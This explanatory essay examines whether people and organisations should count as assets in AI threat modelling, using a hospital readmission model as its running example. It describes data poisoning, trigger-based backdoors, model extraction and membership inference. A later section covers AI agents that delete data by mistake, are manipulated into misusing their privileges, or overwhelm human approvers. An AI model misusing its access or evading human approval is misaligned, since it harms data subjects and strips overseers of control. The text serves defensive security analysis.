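# People and organisations as assets in AI threat modelling

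## What a threat model is and who takes part in an AI system

Threat modelling is a way of working out what in a system needs protection and what could harm it, preferably before anything goes wrong. It usually produces a list of valuable things and the dangers to each, which a security team uses to decide where to spend its time and money. Software engineers did this long before AI became a concern. In 2020 the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) published *AI Cybersecurity Challenges*, a threat model for AI in general, prepared with help from a working group that included people from Airbus, Mastercard, several universities and national authorities. Besides datasets, models and computers, its list of things to protect includes a group headed "actors": the firms that supply data, the developers, the cloud companies and the people who use the results.

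Suppose a hospital network wants fewer patients to come back soon after discharge. To flag patients who are likely to be readmitted within a month, it builds a model, a program that finds patterns in past cases and applies them to new ones. The network has too few records of its own, so partner hospitals contribute theirs but keep ownership. A data broker sells the network patients' addresses and household incomes, because circumstances at home affect the odds of a relapse. A contract developer writes the code and trains the model. A cloud host rents out the computers for training and daily use. Nurses read the flags and decide who gets a follow-up call.

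The hospital employs the nurses, but like the other four parties, they are not part of the small project team responsible for the model. Patients appear in all the records but do not operate any part of the system.

### The five steps

ENISA breaks threat modelling into five steps. For the hospital they would go roughly like this:

1. Identify the objectives, which are the security properties the system should have. The hospital wants records to stay private, flags to be right, and flags to reach the ward before the patient leaves.
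2. Survey the system. The team draws a map of the components, how they interact and which outside systems they depend on. A good map also marks the trust boundaries, the lines where data or control passes between parties that the hospital trusts differently.
3. Identify the assets. An asset is anything that has value to a person or organisation and therefore needs protection. The patient records are one, and so is the trained model.
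4. Identify the threats. A threat is something that could harm an asset, on purpose or by accident, so that the system misses one of its objectives. The broker might send a file in which half the incomes are wrong.
5. Identify the vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets a threat reach an asset. If the hospital loads the broker's file without checking it, that is one.

ENISA put most of its effort into the third and fourth steps. It examined the assets singly and in groups, asked how each could fail, and identified 74 threats in eight categories, which cover events as different as sabotage, earthquakes and lawsuits. Some threats appear in more than one category because, for example, an employee can ruin a dataset by accident or on purpose. ENISA mostly skipped the fifth step, which is reasonable because vulnerabilities depend on the particular system, and ENISA cannot know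 whether the hospital checks its files. Its document is therefore closer to a catalogue for building threat models than to a finished threat model.

ENISA takes its definition of risk from ISO 27005, a widely used standard for managing security risk, under which risks emerge when threats "abuse vulnerabilities of assets to generate harm for the organisation". The broker's files can harm the hospital only if a file is bad and the hospital fails to inspect and reject it. The size of the risk depends on how probable an event is and what impact it would have, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes risk assessment as determining both.

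The ISO wording covers only harm to the organisation, which is a bit narrow for a hospital. ENISA points out that EU data protection law links security duties to the risk for the people the data describes. A leak that does the hospital very little harm could still be serious for a patient.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

For the first step, naming the objectives, security specialists have a standard vocabulary of three properties.

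NIST defines confidentiality as preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information, which covers personal privacy as well as trade secrets. The hospital loses confidentiality if the cloud host leaves a folder of discharge records open to the internet. An outsider who never touches a file may also be able to question the finished AI model and work out from its answers that a certain patient's records were in the training data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by NIST, mostly calls this property "privacy", as researchers in the field tend to do.

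Integrity means guarding information against improper modification or destruction. Suppose someone edits the old records so that heart patients seem never to return. The developer trains the model on the altered records, the software runs without an error message, and the model stops flagging heart patients.

Availability means that authorised people can reach and use the system when they need it. If the cloud host has an outage, the nurses send patients home without any flags to guide them. A model can also become unavailable in practice while every server is running. Vassilev and colleagues class it as an availability attack when someone corrupts the training data so heavily that the model is useless.

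ENISA uses a longer list, which includes safety, transparency, explainability and accountability, but it derives the effects on these from the basic three. Safety may suffer when integrity or availability does. Accountability may suffer when integrity does, because it becomes harder to tell who took an action. This approach is simple but rather coarse. If nobody could ever explain a model, but it runs exactly as its developer built it and on untouched data, it has lost none of the basic three, so the derivation would show no problem with explainability.

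### The life of a model, and who is there for it

ENISA divides the life of an AI system into twelve stages and names the actors at each. The table merges the twelve into seven. "Developers" here includes data engineers, who collect and clean data, and data scientists, who analyse it and build models. A model provider is a third party that supplies a trained model.

| Stage | What happens | Who acts |
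|---|---|---|
| Setting the goal | Choose the question the model should answer and a measure of success | Data owners, developers, end users |
| Data collection | Bring data together from its various sources | Data owners, data brokers, developers, cloud providers, end users |
| Data preparation | Explore, clean and label the data, turn it into numbers, drop what adds little | Developers; data owners and end users help with exploration |
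| Training and tuning | Adjust the model until its outputs fit the known answers | Developers, cloud providers; model providers if the work starts from a ready-made model |
| Deployment | Make the trained model available to its users | Developers |
| Maintenance | Watch for falling accuracy and retrain | Developers, end users |
| Review | Check whether the model is worth what it costs | End users |

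Data collection involves the most participants of any stage, and in the hospital's case it is also the most difficult. ENISA describes a conflict between data owners, who keep their data separate to control access and protect privacy, and the analysis, which requires combining that data. The system's designer has to combine it without breaking any owner's rules. With several partner hospitals and a broker, a single column in the developer's spreadsheet could be subject to several sets of rules.

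ENISA assumes in a footnote that the data sources for AI "have been protected and are considered to be secure", but its own list of threats includes the compromise of data brokers and providers, who can corrupt the data they send, deliberately or by accident. ENISA may have made the assumption only to keep the scope manageable. A hospital that copied it into its own threat model would miss one of the more likely sources of trouble.

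To train the model, the developer uses a few years of old cases, each labelled to show whether the patient came back. The training program repeatedly feeds these cases to the model, compares each output with the label, and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to reduce the difference. The developer holds some cases back, often around a fifth, to test the model on patients who were not in the training data. Tuning means choosing the settings that the data alone cannot determine, such as how many cases to feed in at a time. The developer can instead buy or download a model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with a smaller amount of local data, which saves a lot of work and brings in another outside party.

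After deployment, a new regulation might change what counts as a readmission, or the patient population might slowly age, and the flags would become less accurate. The hospital would usually retrain the model on recent data, which means collecting data again and involving everyone who takes part in that step. The people who supplied data at the start therefore continue to influence the model for as long as it is in use.

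The table may be wrong to leave cloud providers out of deployment. ENISA lists them as acting in data collection, training and tuning, but it also describes deployment as putting the model on a device or in the cloud. The provider hosting the hospital's model would be involved every day until someone switched the model off.

The hospital's system, with five outside parties, is a fairly mild case of work being split between organisations. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish predictive AI, such as the hospital's model, from generative AI, which produces text or images. They observe that with generative AI, separate organisations even more often collect the data, train the model, deploy it and build applications on top of it.

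Attackers also target arrangements like this outside AI. The *Threat Landscape Report 2025* from CERT-EU, the service that defends the EU's own institutions against cyberattacks, records 178 cases of malicious activity against 90 partner organisations. The attackers used trusted relationships to try to reach the institutions, mainly through phishing emails from hijacked partner accounts and data exposed in partners' breaches. CERT-EU also tracked malicious activity that affected 32 service providers. One had access to an EU body's internal systems, and its compromise led to a significant incident. These figures count hostile activity rather than successful break-ins and concern IT in general, but the hospital has the same kind of relationship with its developer and its cloud host.

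### Four kinds of attack

AI systems share many security problems with other software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. Four kinds of attack are specific to systems that learn from data. Two happen during training, and the other two usually target the finished model.

Poisoning means changing the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker can add false records, alter real ones or switch the labels. Crude poisoning lowers the model's accuracy for everyone and tends to show up in routine tests. Targeted poisoning spoils the output for only a few chosen cases, and Vassilev and colleagues call it notoriously hard to defend against.

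A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. ENISA gives the example of a surveillance camera trained on images in which a certain pixel pattern was labelled "policeman", so that a gunman wearing a T-shirt with that pattern walks past without setting off an alarm. An attacker who plants a backdoor through the data needs access to the system twice, first to add the trigger to the training set and later to show it to the finished model. Someone who controls the source code can also plant a backdoor.

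Model theft, or model extraction, means learning enough about a model to copy it. An outsider does this by sending the model many queries and studying the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, this can't produce an exact copy, but it can produce a model that performs about as well as the original. The thief can then use the copy to prepare other attacks. A contract developer could presumably copy the model file directly.

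Inference about training data means using a trained model to recover facts about the records it was trained on. In membership inference, the attacker tests whether a particular person's record was in the training set, often by checking whether the model's output fits that record unusually well. Membership alone can be sensitive. If everyone in a medical study has the same rare disease, learning that a neighbour took part reveals their diagnosis.

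Vassilev and colleagues say that real poisoning attacks are difficult to carry out because the attacker needs some control over training, and they describe three cases. In 2016, Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, in less than a day. At around the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to skew Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed the malware-checking service VirusTotal a stream of nearly identical ransomware samples so that it would misclassify that family of ransomware. All three attacks took place after release and relied on the system continuing to update itself on incoming data. The hospital's model would be vulnerable in the same way each time the developer retrained it, and the partner hospitals and the broker could poison it without breaking in, because they already supply records for training.

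## Why people and organisations are listed as assets

ENISA sorts the assets of an AI system into six categories: data, models, actors, processes, environment and tools, and artefacts. Artefacts are assorted documents and designs, from access lists to business models. An annex describes 72 assets, eight of them actors: cloud providers, data engineers, data owners, data brokers or providers, developers (with data scientists and designers), model providers, end users, and "service consumers", who use a ready-made model, often through someone else's service. Every party to the hospital's project fits at least one of these eight entries.

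ENISA gives little argument for listing people and organisations as assets. It only adds to its general definition of an asset that, for AI, assets are also things "crucial to meet the needs for which they are being used", which would include a contract developer. ENISA also says that developers' experience and capacity are key to secure AI, and that the experience and knowledge of the people involved can introduce unintended bias. So people are listed partly because the system needs them and partly because they can harm it. Only the first is a reason to call someone an asset, and ENISA confuses the two when it describes the threats.

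### The threats to actors

In a second annex, ENISA provides a table of threats and the asset categories each one affects. Actors are among the affected assets in 12 of the table's 96 rows, which contain ten different threats and two repeats.

| Threat | How it comes about | Other assets affected |
|---|---|---|
| Insider threat | Developers deliberately expose data or models, for example out of revenge | None |
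| Compromise of data brokers or providers | A supplier sends bad data, deliberately or by accident | None |
| Bias introduced by data owners | Owners hide information for business reasons, or know the raw data too poorly to supply good data | None |
| Misconfiguration or mishandling | Developers expose data or set the system up wrongly by mistake | None |
| Third parties' lack of data protection compliance | A supplier of data, software libraries or models breaks data protection rules | None |
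| Compromised and limited results | Owners withhold data, engineers tamper with it or leave some out, users misunderstand the results | Models, artefacts |
| Model poisoning | Someone exploits a weakness at a cloud provider to replace the model file | Models |
| Misclassification through adversarial examples | A party with access to the model manipulates it, or feeds it inputs designed to produce wrong outputs | Processes |
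| Reduced effectiveness of results | Users misuse the system, miss the signs that it needs retraining, or feed it data that makes it worse | Processes |
| Erroneous configuration of models | Users or experts apply a model to a situation that it does not suit | Processes |

Two further rows, both about the disclosure of personal information, give "all assets" as affected, which would include actors if ENISA meant it literally.

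"Affected" is an odd word for most of these entries. In eight of the ten threats, the actor causes the damage through malice, carelessness or ignorance. In the other two, which concern data brokers and cloud providers, an outsider may attack the actor to reach the system. No threat covers cases where the actor is simply the one harmed, such as a developer falling ill, and none covers a developer resigning. ENISA's definitions allow for harm to people, since unintentional damage includes injury to persons and a disaster may cause loss of life. But under natural disasters it lists only environment and tools as affected, so the table leaves out people hurt in an earthquake.

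The list above leaves out three threats that seem to belong with the actors. A third-party provider, such as a cloud or storage company, can fail. A supplier can breach a service level agreement, the part of a contract that sets how well it must perform. An organisation can also face vendor lock-in, meaning it depends on a single supplier without a realistic alternative. ENISA puts all three under environment and tools, but if a cloud host is an asset, its failure ought to be one of the clearest threats to it.

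One could defend this on the grounds that the hospital loses computing time when its cloud host fails, and ENISA lists "cloud", the technology, separately among the tools. But the same reasoning would put the threat of a bad broker under data, since the hospital loses good data, and ENISA files that threat under actors alone. It also puts bias that data owners introduce on purpose under data, and bias that they introduce by accident under actors. It is hard to find a rule behind these choices. ENISA calls the mapping of assets an ongoing task that will need time to mature, which is fair for a first attempt. For now, a hospital that searched the table for threats to actors would find the vengeful developer but miss the failing cloud host.

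### Older inventories

France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, put people on an asset list for information systems in general a year before ENISA did. *EBIOS Risk Manager* (ANSSI, 2019) separates business assets from supporting assets. A business asset is the information or process that an organisation ultimately wants to protect, and a supporting asset is something a business asset depends on. For the hospital, deciding which patients get a follow-up call is a business asset, and the server that runs the model is a supporting asset.

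ANSSI's list of supporting assets covers hardware, software and networks, but it also has an entry called "individual", with employees, trainees, service providers and maintenance personnel as examples. Paper documents and conversations are listed next to it, which suggests that one reason for the entry is that people, like disks, can hold information. An attacker who wants patient records may find it easier to talk to a maintenance technician than to break into the server.

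*EBIOS Risk Manager* covers partner organisations in a separate workshop, where participants identify the stakeholders around a system, rate how much of a threat each one poses, and look for attack routes that pass through them. The technician who services the hospital's machines would be a supporting asset, while the company that sends the technician would be a stakeholder. ENISA puts both kinds of party in one category, which may partly explain why its threat table is so uneven.

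Unlike ENISA, ANSSI includes the loss of key staff, key suppliers and implicit knowledge among the kinds of damage that an organisation should consider. Implicit knowledge includes know-how that one generation of staff hands on to the next. If the hospital's only experienced data engineer retires, it could lose both key staff and implicit knowledge.

ISO 27005, the international standard that supplies ENISA's definition of risk, no longer relies on asset lists alone. Two standards bodies, ISO and the IEC, produce it jointly. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2018), was based on listing assets, then threats, then vulnerabilities, and had an annex on identifying and valuing assets. According to its introduction, however, ISO/IEC 27001, the standard it supports, had already stopped requiring that method. The fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity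 and privacy protection* (2022), includes an event-based approach alongside the asset-based one, so an organisation can start from possible events instead of an inventory.

The 2022 ISO/IEC definitions mention people in at least two places. ISO/IEC includes people, along with capital, time and technology, in its explanation of an organisation's capabilities. It also lists human, environmental and technical as the three types of risk source, and notes that a human source can be intentional or unintentional. The hospital could therefore record its developer as both a resource and a source of risk without deciding whether the developer is an asset.

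### The case for listing people

Nobody in this literature spells the argument out in full, but it seems to go like this:

1. An asset is anything that a system needs and could lose.
2. An AI system needs the knowledge, the access and the good conduct of particular people and organisations.
3. A threat model should contain an inventory of all the assets.
4. So the inventory should contain those people and organisations.

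The first premise is too broad. The hospital's model needs electricity, a telephone network for the follow-up calls and a public that still goes to hospital, but an inventory that listed all of these would not be useful. ENISA's list is somewhat too broad in this way, with entries such as "use case" and "data displays and plots". ANSSI's version is narrower because the team has to link each supporting asset to a business asset. Under that rule, the inventory includes the person who can change the readmission model's training data but not a radiology trainee who has nothing to do with the model.

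*Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024) includes an example of the second premise. The paper presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that suggests threats after a user has drawn a diagram of an AI system. The researchers tried it at a legal advisory company that wanted a language model to draft objection letters. They and the company decided that errors in the letters were not so critical, because a legal advisor would check each one by hand, and that an outage was not critical, because staff could still write the letters themselves. They therefore chose confidentiality as the goal, and the tool displayed four assets: customer information, case files, the prompts and the outputs.

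So two of the three basic security properties depended on the staff, but the list on the screen contained only data. Suppose the advisor starts to skim after a few hundred good letters. Errors in the letters then matter a great deal, but nothing on the list would prompt anyone to check. The hospital has the same problem if it relies on nurses to overrule a flag that makes no sense.

The word "particular" in the second premise needs more care. The hospital needs nurses for the model to work, but probably not any one nurse. It may need this particular contract developer, especially if nobody else knows why the training data leaves out certain cases. ENISA lists "lack of documentation" as a threat and recommends that developers justify and record their choices, including the alternatives they rejected. With such a record, the hospital would still need a developer, but not necessarily this one.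 Its dependence on a particular person is therefore a matter of degree, and the hospital can reduce it, which is arguably the best practical reason for listing that person by name.

The third premise raises the question of what an inventory is for. ENISA wants one so that it can match threats to assets and direct protective measures to each asset's owner. ANSSI's template instead records the person or entity *responsible* for each asset, which suits a developer better because nobody owns a contractor. The project team may well not know who at the hospital would notice if the developer's account were still open a year after the contract ended.

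Even so, the premises support a slightly weaker conclusion, that people and organisations belong somewhere in the threat model, though not necessarily in the same list as the datasets. ANSSI's separate workshop for partner organisations is a working alternative.

### Objections

A person does not have confidentiality or integrity in the technical sense. ENISA's table lists confidentiality, integrity and availability as the properties at stake in the insider threat, but the description makes clear that the threat mainly affects the data and the models. The objection seems right for confidentiality and integrity. Availability is different, because a developer can be ill, on strike or working for a competitor, and the hospital then lacks something it needs, much as it does when a server is down.

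ANSSI uses "integrity" of staff in the everyday sense of honesty. In its advice on judging how easily an attacker could recruit an insider, it counts background checks as some assurance of integrity. It also warns that poorly paid and poorly regarded people are easier to corrupt. This differs from the integrity of a file, but it points to a protective measure, treating people decently, that a list of only files and servers would not lead to.

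A second objection is that a security team should list the developer's account and knowledge instead of the developer, because those are what need protection. This works well for access, and better than listing the person, because the hospital can close an account in minutes. It works for knowledge only as far as people can write down what they know. It does not really work for conduct. A developer who has taken a bribe logs in with a valid account and stays within the access rules. The hospital was relying on the developer's honesty, and the team has no separate object to list in its place.

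Three researchers at Intel have built a whole method without any people among the assets. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, name eight types of AI asset:

- inputs to the model
- outputs
- details about the outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts
- hyperparameters, the settings that govern the design and training of the model
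- the criteria for validating and monitoring the model
- the results of that validation and monitoring

The analyst asks what an adversary could do to each asset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues find the usual three properties too coarse for this. They divide confidentiality into four capabilities, from reading the whole asset down to observing how often someone uses it. They also divide integrity into four, from changing anything at will down to "contributing", which means adding data without being able to read the rest. Availability remains a single capability. They describe each known attack by the minimum capabilities it requires. A backdoor attack, for example, requires the ability to contribute to the training data and to make limited changes to the inputs of the finished model. The attack is possible in any system whose weaknesses give an adversary both capabilities.

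In the hospital example, the broker can contribute, and so can anyone who breaks into the broker's systems. The security team can see that exposure without judging the broker's character. The method treats people as adversaries with different levels of access and as suppliers whose reputation affects how far to trust a component, but never as assets to protect.

Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues define an asset as "a valuable object which requires protection". They include things that are valuable only because they protect other assets or serve as a stepping stone towards them, such as a cryptographic key that protects personal data. An administrator who holds the key is also a stepping stone, so only the word "object" seems to exclude the administrator.

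The Intel method has no obvious place for some of the ten threats in ENISA's table. It handles the insider who leaks a model, since that involves reading the model parameters, and it handles the corrupt broker. But it has no obvious place for a nurse who misreads a flag, because the input, the model and the output are all as they should be, or for a supplier that breaks data protection law with no attacker involved. The same is true of a developer who resigns, a case ENISA omits. The Intel method looks for what adversaries can do, and its eight non-human asset types may well be enough for that purpose. ENISA also counts accidents as threats, which makes it much harder to leave people out.

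The last objection is moral. A hospital protects an asset for the hospital's sake, but a developer or a nurse, unlike a server, has interests that may differ from the hospital's. Anyone who thinks of staff as assets will tend to think of measures that protect the hospital and may well be bad for the person, such as monitoring their screens or making it harder for them to leave.

One reply is that the term "supporting asset" describes dependence and does not imply ownership. The hospital's list also includes the cloud host's computers, which the hospital does not own. *EBIOS Risk Manager* also treats harm to people as damage in its own right. Its examples of impact include occupational accidents, disease and loss of life, and its model scale for severity includes people's safety at every level.

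ENISA comes close to this when it discusses EU data protection law, writing that the "asset" which security measures must protect is people's unconstrained exercise of their rights, and not only the information. That would put the interests of individuals at the centre of the threat model. But ENISA does not apply the idea in its taxonomy, which lists eight actors, all because of what they do for the system, and has no entry for a patient. The moral objection is therefore strong against ENISA's list but weaker against the general idea of listing people.

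### Later threat models

ThreatFinderAI, which von der Assen and colleagues built on ENISA's taxonomy, keeps "actor" as a kind of item that users can place in the diagram. Its drawing library has 72 symbols for AI assets, the same number as in ENISA's annex. But when von der Assen and colleagues explain what an asset is, they mention only functions and data. In their main example of a threat, training data from an untrusted actor is a clue that poisoning is possible.

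They also asked seven people without security training to recreate an expert-made threat model of a clinical data platform. Four of them, including a pharmacist with little understanding of AI, found all the threats that the experts considered relevant. This is encouraging for catalogues like ENISA's, although the group was small. The result is not evidence for or against the actor category, because nobody used a version of the tool without it.

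*Asset-Oriented Threat Analysis for Large Language Model Systems* (Karagjaur, 2025), a University of Tartu master's thesis that draws on 45 sources, omits people and organisations as a category of asset. It keeps the older split between business assets and the "system assets" that support them, and lists seven of each. The closest any of them comes to a person or an organisation is the process of developing the model, which involves a great deal of human work in data collection, design, training and quality assurance. Karagjaur considers that this process could become unavailable if someone blocked access to the tools and procedures, but does not mention that the people who run it might leave.

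One of these three later models keeps actors and two leave them out, though three is too few to call a trend. The two that leave them out both start from a catalogue of deliberate attacks. The hospital could reasonably use either one to look for ways an adversary might corrupt or steal its model, but it would still need to record elsewhere that only one developer knows how its model works.

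## When a stakeholder is the target, the route or the attacker

ENISA's threat table marks an actor as "affected" whether the actor suffers the harm, passes it on or causes it. It helps to name these positions separately. The target is the person or thing that suffers the harm. The route is the path by which harm reaches something else. The attacker is the source of the harm, although the word doesn't quite fit someone who was only careless.

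In one fraud, an attacker used voice-mimicking software to persuade an employee of an energy company to make a bank transfer. The target was the company, which lost $240,000, and the employee was the attacker's route to its money. The case comes from *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Threat Ontology and definitions* (2025), a specification from ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body.

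ENISA lists some people as both assets and threat actors. Its threat actors include cybercriminals, hostile states, competitors and "company insiders", meaning employees and contractors with access to an organisation's networks. Malicious insiders might steal or sabotage a dataset, and others might corrupt one by accident. An engineer at the hospital's contract developer therefore belongs in both categories. That is reasonable in itself, since a hospital can depend on an engineer and still guard against them, as banks do with cashiers.

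The threat table combines the two lists. For inputs designed to fool a model, ENISA counts actors as affected because they "have access to models and data sets". But when someone replaces a working model with one that has a backdoor, ENISA names cloud providers as possible culprits and lists only the model as affected.

ETSI defines a threat as a combination of an asset, a threat agent and an adverse action by that agent on that asset. This covers the target and the attacker but not the route, so a phishing attack becomes two threats. An outsider first captures an engineer's password, then uses it to alter the patient records. ETSI points out that a simple tree of threat types does not easily express composite attacks like this, and prefers to describe how things relate to each other. That seems right for people too, because "attacker" describes what someone such as a developer does on a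 particular occasion, not a kind of party. A hospital therefore cannot permanently sort its stakeholders into assets and attackers.

### Two ways to keep the positions apart

*EBIOS Risk Manager* covers these positions in different workshops. The second workshop covers "risk origins", the people or groups who might attack, and what each wants. One risk origin is the "avenger", such as a dismissed employee or a service provider whose contract the organisation did not renew. Avengers are dangerous because they are determined and have inside knowledge. The third workshop covers stakeholders and the attack routes through them.

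A party can be both a stakeholder and a risk origin. Suppose one of the partner hospitals also competes with the hospital network for patients. *EBIOS Risk Manager* has the team study the partner only as a stakeholder in the third workshop. The team asks how someone could reach the hospital network through the partner, and deals with the rivalry elsewhere. The rivalry may still affect the partner's rating, because the team rates stakeholders partly on trust, which includes whether their interests might conflict with the hospital network's. The team can drop that criterion for a party that an attacker would use only as an intermediary.

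ANSSI's *Guide EBIOS RM* (2024) includes a worked example in which a competitor wants to steal a vaccine maker's research. The competitor is the attacker and has three possible routes: the company's own research network, a partner laboratory that holds some of the research, and the company's IT contractor. ANSSI rates theft through the contractor as almost certain because of the contractor's extensive access and poor security, not its intentions.

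To make these routes harder to use, the vaccine maker should write a security audit into the contractor's contract and look into encrypting the research data. It now sends the laboratory all the data and should send only what the laboratory needs. These measures would hinder the competitor and any thief nobody had thought of, though they would not make the competitor less interested in the research.

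Stakeholders are also distinct from supporting assets, such as servers and staff. According to ANSSI's *Structurer les mesures de traitement du risque*, a method sheet for the same approach, the sponsor of a study can generally impose security measures on supporting assets but not on stakeholders. Because the distinction depends on control, even part of an organisation can be a stakeholder, and the sheet's examples include IT support services and foreign subsidiaries. The contract developer's account on the hospital's servers is a supporting asset because the hospital can close it. The hospital does not control the developer's office network, so it can only negotiate with the developer over that network's security.

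An organisation can sometimes move this boundary. In the vaccine example, an attacker could tamper with the devices that an equipment supplier uses for maintenance. ANSSI suggests that the company's IT department manage these devices and hand them to the supplier on site. The supplier remains a stakeholder, but the company now controls its most dangerous equipment. The hospital could do the same by lending its own laptops to the contract developer.

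*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems* (Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues, 2025) takes a second approach, leaving people off the asset list. Its assets are data, models, infrastructure and the interfaces through which other software queries a model. People appear as "entities", which are either users, such as data scientists and engineers, or adversaries, such as competitors, criminals and insiders who corrupt datasets.

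The function AC(*a*, *E*) connects the two lists by giving the level of access, from none to full control, that entity *E* has to asset *a*. In practice it is a table with a row for each entity and a column for each asset. The engineer's row would have "write" under the training records and "none" under the hospital's payroll. An outsider who takes over the engineer's account gets the same access, so the security team can see which assets that route exposes without judging the engineer.

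The division of entities works less well. Foundjem and colleagues describe users as legitimate and adversaries as malicious, so an engineer who accepts a bribe moves from one group to the other but keeps the same access. A careless engineer remains a user, and the damage they cause has no obvious heading. The paper also defines an asset as a valuable resource that an organisation owns, which leaves nowhere to record harm to a person. The access table is still worth copying, even for a team that lists people as assets.

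### One engineer, four cases

Suppose an engineer at the contract developer can edit the training records on the hospital's servers, and the records of most heart patients who were readmitted go missing. If nobody notices before the next retraining, the model will stop flagging heart patients. The damage is the same in each case below, but the suitable protection differs.

| What happened | The engineer's position | Protection that fits |
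|---|---|---|
| An outsider tricked the engineer into revealing a password, then deleted the records | Route | A login that requires a physical security key; fast reporting of suspicious messages |
| The engineer deleted them by mistake | Source, without intent | Automatic checks before training; backups; a manageable workload |
| A rival paid the engineer to delete them | Attacker, and the rival's route | A second person's approval for deletions; logs that the engineer cannot edit |
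| A criminal threatened the engineer's family | Target and route | A second person's approval; a confidential way to ask for help |

After a phishing attack, the hospital mostly needs to hear about it quickly. If engineers expect punishment for clicking on a bad link, they will probably take longer to report it. Punishment makes more sense for bribery, because someone considering a bribe can weigh the money against the risk of prosecution.

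A bribed engineer is hard to classify. ENISA would call this person a malicious insider, while ANSSI treats bribery as a step in someone else's attack. In the vaccine example, the competitor can bribe a researcher, bribe a cleaner or send phishing emails to the human resources department. Both descriptions of the engineer are accurate, because the engineer has agreed to help and the rival needs that help.

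The right measure also depends on what access the bribed person has. The vaccine maker's researcher can collect the files at a desk, since nobody monitors that work. The cleaner cannot log in, but can plug an infected USB stick into a research computer, because the cleaner works outside working hours and the USB ports are unrestricted. Monitoring file access might catch the researcher, and blocking the ports would stop the cleaner.

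Threat models seem to give coercion little attention. ENISA mentions "revenge or extortion" as reasons developers might expose data, which could mean that the developer is extorting the hospital or that someone is extorting the developer. The hospital needs to stop a developer who is extorting it, but help one who is being extorted. Disciplinary rules will do little to deter someone whose family is in danger. Requiring a second person's approval protects the developer as well as the records, because a criminal can no longer succeed by threatening one person, although a determined criminal could threaten both people.

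A second approval would help in all four cases, so it is a good place to start if the hospital can adopt only one measure. It would not stop the engineer from copying the records, because approval is needed only to change or delete them. The hospital can require it without the contract developer's consent, since the records are on the hospital's servers. The developer's management mostly decides the engineer's workload and whether the engineer has a confidential way to ask for help.

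### An AI agent with an employee's permissions

Now suppose the engineer has an AI agent clean new records. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out steps such as opening files and running code. *Analysis of attacks on AI systems* (2026), a white paper from the French industry groups Campus Cyber and Hub France IA, defines an autonomous agent by its ability to make independent decisions and interact with its environment. The engineer's agent works under the engineer's login, so when it deletes the heart patients' records because they look like duplicates, the log contains only the engineer's name.

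The labels "model", "tool" and "actor" each fit part of the agent, so it is not obvious which one to list it under. The trained model is a file that someone could steal or poison. The software around the model, which gives it access to files and runs its commands, is a tool. When the two run with a login, they are an actor that is hard to distinguish from the engineer on the hospital's server. Foundjem and colleagues allow an entity to be a program as well as a person, so the agent can have its own row in the access table, though for now that row lists the same access as the engineer's.

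An ordinary script can be treated as a tool, and the engineer held answerable for using it, because it follows steps that somebody wrote in advance. This works less well for an agent, because the engineer did not choose its steps and may not be able to predict them.

An agent can also be the target, the route or the source of the harm. It is the source when it deletes good records by mistake. Campus Cyber and Hub France IA describe how an attacker can alter an agent's parameters to divert it from its task, which makes it a target, or manipulate it into misusing its privileges, which makes it a route. They also warn that attackers can flood a human supervisor with requests until the supervisor approves them automatically. The supervisor, who was meant to be a safeguard, then becomes part of the route. This is a problem for the second approval recommended above, since an agent could propose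 hundreds of deletions in a night.

In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella (2026), argues that companies should treat AI models much like powerful employees. Engineers could trace the behaviour of older software to particular lines of code, but they cannot trace a model's behaviour to particular training data or internal numbers. Companies nevertheless let models handle sensitive data and take critical actions. Any capable actor with that much access can make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, even if it is not malicious. Companies have decades of practice in managing employees with this kind of access, so Nadella recommends using the same methods for models by giving each one an identity, limiting its privileges, logging its actions and containing it.

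Nadella argues that these controls have to sit outside the model. He also says that no model should check its own work, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop one in the middle of a task. Eleven months earlier, Microsoft's *Beware of double agents* (2025) had advised organisations to treat AI "as a teammate, not a threat", though it also warned that some agents might become double agents. The two positions are closer than they sound, because a teammate with access is an insider. The advice suits Microsoft's business, since the company sells both AI agents and software for managing them, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

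Deterrence and liability work differently for AI agents than for employees. The contract developer can dismiss a bribed engineer and a court can punish one, which discourages some people from taking bribes, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. *EBIOS Risk Manager* rates possible attackers partly by their motivation, and it is unclear what motivation a team should enter for an agent that deleted records by mistake.

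This is a good reason not to think of agents as employees, but a weak reason to reject the measures, because limited privileges and containment do not rely on fear of punishment. Deterrence does not stop a phishing attack on an engineer either, and hospitals still limit engineers' access. Logs are less useful with agents, because they can discourage a person from doing wrong but can only help people find out what an agent did. The hospital should therefore rely more on limits that apply before the agent acts.

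Nadella holds that a company cannot outsource responsibility for what AI does on its behalf, whatever assurances the model provider gives. That rules out blaming the agent, but it does not settle whether the engineer, the contract developer or the hospital should answer for the missing records. They need to agree on this before the agent starts work. Neely (2026) adds in *Treat your AI models as insider risk* that an agent's capability is separate from its authority, so being able to clean records well is not a reason to let it delete them.

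The hospital would probably do best to list the agent in its threat model as an actor with its own account. The agent could read new records and propose deletions in batches small enough for a person to check, and a named engineer would be responsible for the result. The hospital can enforce these rules on its own servers, so in ANSSI's terms the agent is a supporting asset. The hospital cannot control how the provider trained the agent's underlying model, so the provider is a stakeholder.

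## Data owners

Some of the records that the engineer damaged came from the partner hospitals. A data owner is whoever controls a dataset used to train, test or run an AI system, so each hospital is the data owner for the records it contributes. The patients are data subjects, the people whom the data describes. According to ENISA, data owners are often businesses that give an AI system their own data so that it will do a job for them. A data broker makes money from the data itself. A partner hospital would be both a data owner and a data broker if it charged the network for its records.

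### Owners and controllers

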